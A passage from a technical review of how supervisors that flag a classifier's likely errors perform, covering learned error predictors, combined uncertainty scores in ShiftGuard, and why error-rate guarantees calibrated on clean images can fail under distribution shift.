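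### Learning to predict errors, and combining scores

Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network to predict whether a classifier's answer is wrong. Its input is the features just before the classifier's last layer, and it is trained on held-out images. They compared its squared error with that of using one minus the maximum softmax probability as the prediction. The second network was clearly better than softmax on CIFAR-100 and had an even larger advantage on photographs of 196 car models, but it added almost nothing on CIFAR-10. It hardly improved on an ensemble, whose confidence already contained most of the useful information.

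The second network's lower squared error could come from correcting overconfidence rather than from ranking errors better. But its advantage remained after temperature scaling, which suggests that overconfidence was not the whole explanation. These tests used unaltered images. On shifted images, a learned error predictor can fail badly, as ConfidNet did at new camera locations in the study by Jaeger and colleagues. Such a predictor also uses the classifier's own features, so it can't detect a difference that those features have lost.

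In *ShiftGuard*, combining several scores made the supervisor worse than relying on one. Gogulapati used logistic regression to combine the maximum softmax, the entropy and the distance from the centre of the predicted class. Combining softmax and entropy gave an AUROC of 0.924, and adding the distance lowered it to 0.881. The 5,000 most trusted of 10,000 predictions included 8 errors when the supervisor used entropy alone and 34 when it used all three scores.

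Gogulapati suggests this may be because the regression learns to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank predictions. Most correct predictions have nearly identical softmax values, so small random differences in distance can reorder them. The experiment covered one network, trained once, with a simple distance. Shin and Kim's CANARY, which uses a more selective distance, gained slightly from a combination, so whether combining helps depends on what developers combine and how.

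### Why a guarantee from clean data can fail

Unlike these remedies, *ShiftGuard* offers a guarantee of a particular error rate, but only under conditions that a shift can break. In the earlier example, with a target of at most 5% errors, the chosen entropy threshold accepted 846 of the 1,000 calibration images and 15 of those (1.8%) were misclassified. The upper bound on the error rate was higher, at 4.0%, because it allows for chance and for the many rules that Gogulapati considered.

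The bound treats each accepted image as a draw with the same fixed probability of error, during calibration and afterwards. A dirty lens can change that probability even if it leaves the ranking intact. From the published test counts, the supervisor accepted 89% of right predictions and 25% of wrong ones. The next table keeps both shares fixed and changes only how often the classifier is wrong:

| Classifier's error rate | Error rate among accepted predictions |
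|---|---|
| 7% (measured) | 2% |
| 16% | 5% |
| 25% | 8% |
| 50% | 22% |

Once the classifier is wrong on more than about 16% of images, the supervisor misses its target, even though its AUROC and false alarm rate are unchanged. If corruption also makes the classifier more confident in its errors, the supervisor misses the target at a lower error rate. With a classifier error rate of 16% and half of the errors accepted instead of a quarter, almost 10% of accepted predictions would be wrong. If uncertainty scores rise under corruption, the supervisor rejects more of the errors and misses the target only at a higher error rate.

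Despite its name, *ShiftGuard* has not been tested on shifted images. Gogulapati states that the guarantee does not extend to corrupted images and applied no corruptions, so the experiments don't show how quickly the guarantee would fail.

Kalita and Singh tested a different guarantee on corrupted pictures. It limits how often the supervisor certifies a picture whose predicted label then changes under one of six small alterations. It needs no true labels, because it depends only on how far the logits move. With a threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the supervisor certified between 0.1% and 3.3% of clean pictures but at most 0.8% of corrupted ones. The guarantee held on the corrupted pictures, since no certified picture's label changed. A certified label can still be wrong, however, because the guarantee covers only whether the label changes.

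To get a new error guarantee after a shift, developers need labelled images from the new conditions. By the formula behind *ShiftGuard*'s bound, a developer who fixes a single threshold in advance needs at least 59 accepted images with no errors to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. Gogulapati's larger set of rules requires 171 for the same guarantee. Any errors among the images raise the number needed, and the guarantee covers only the conditions in which the developer collected them.
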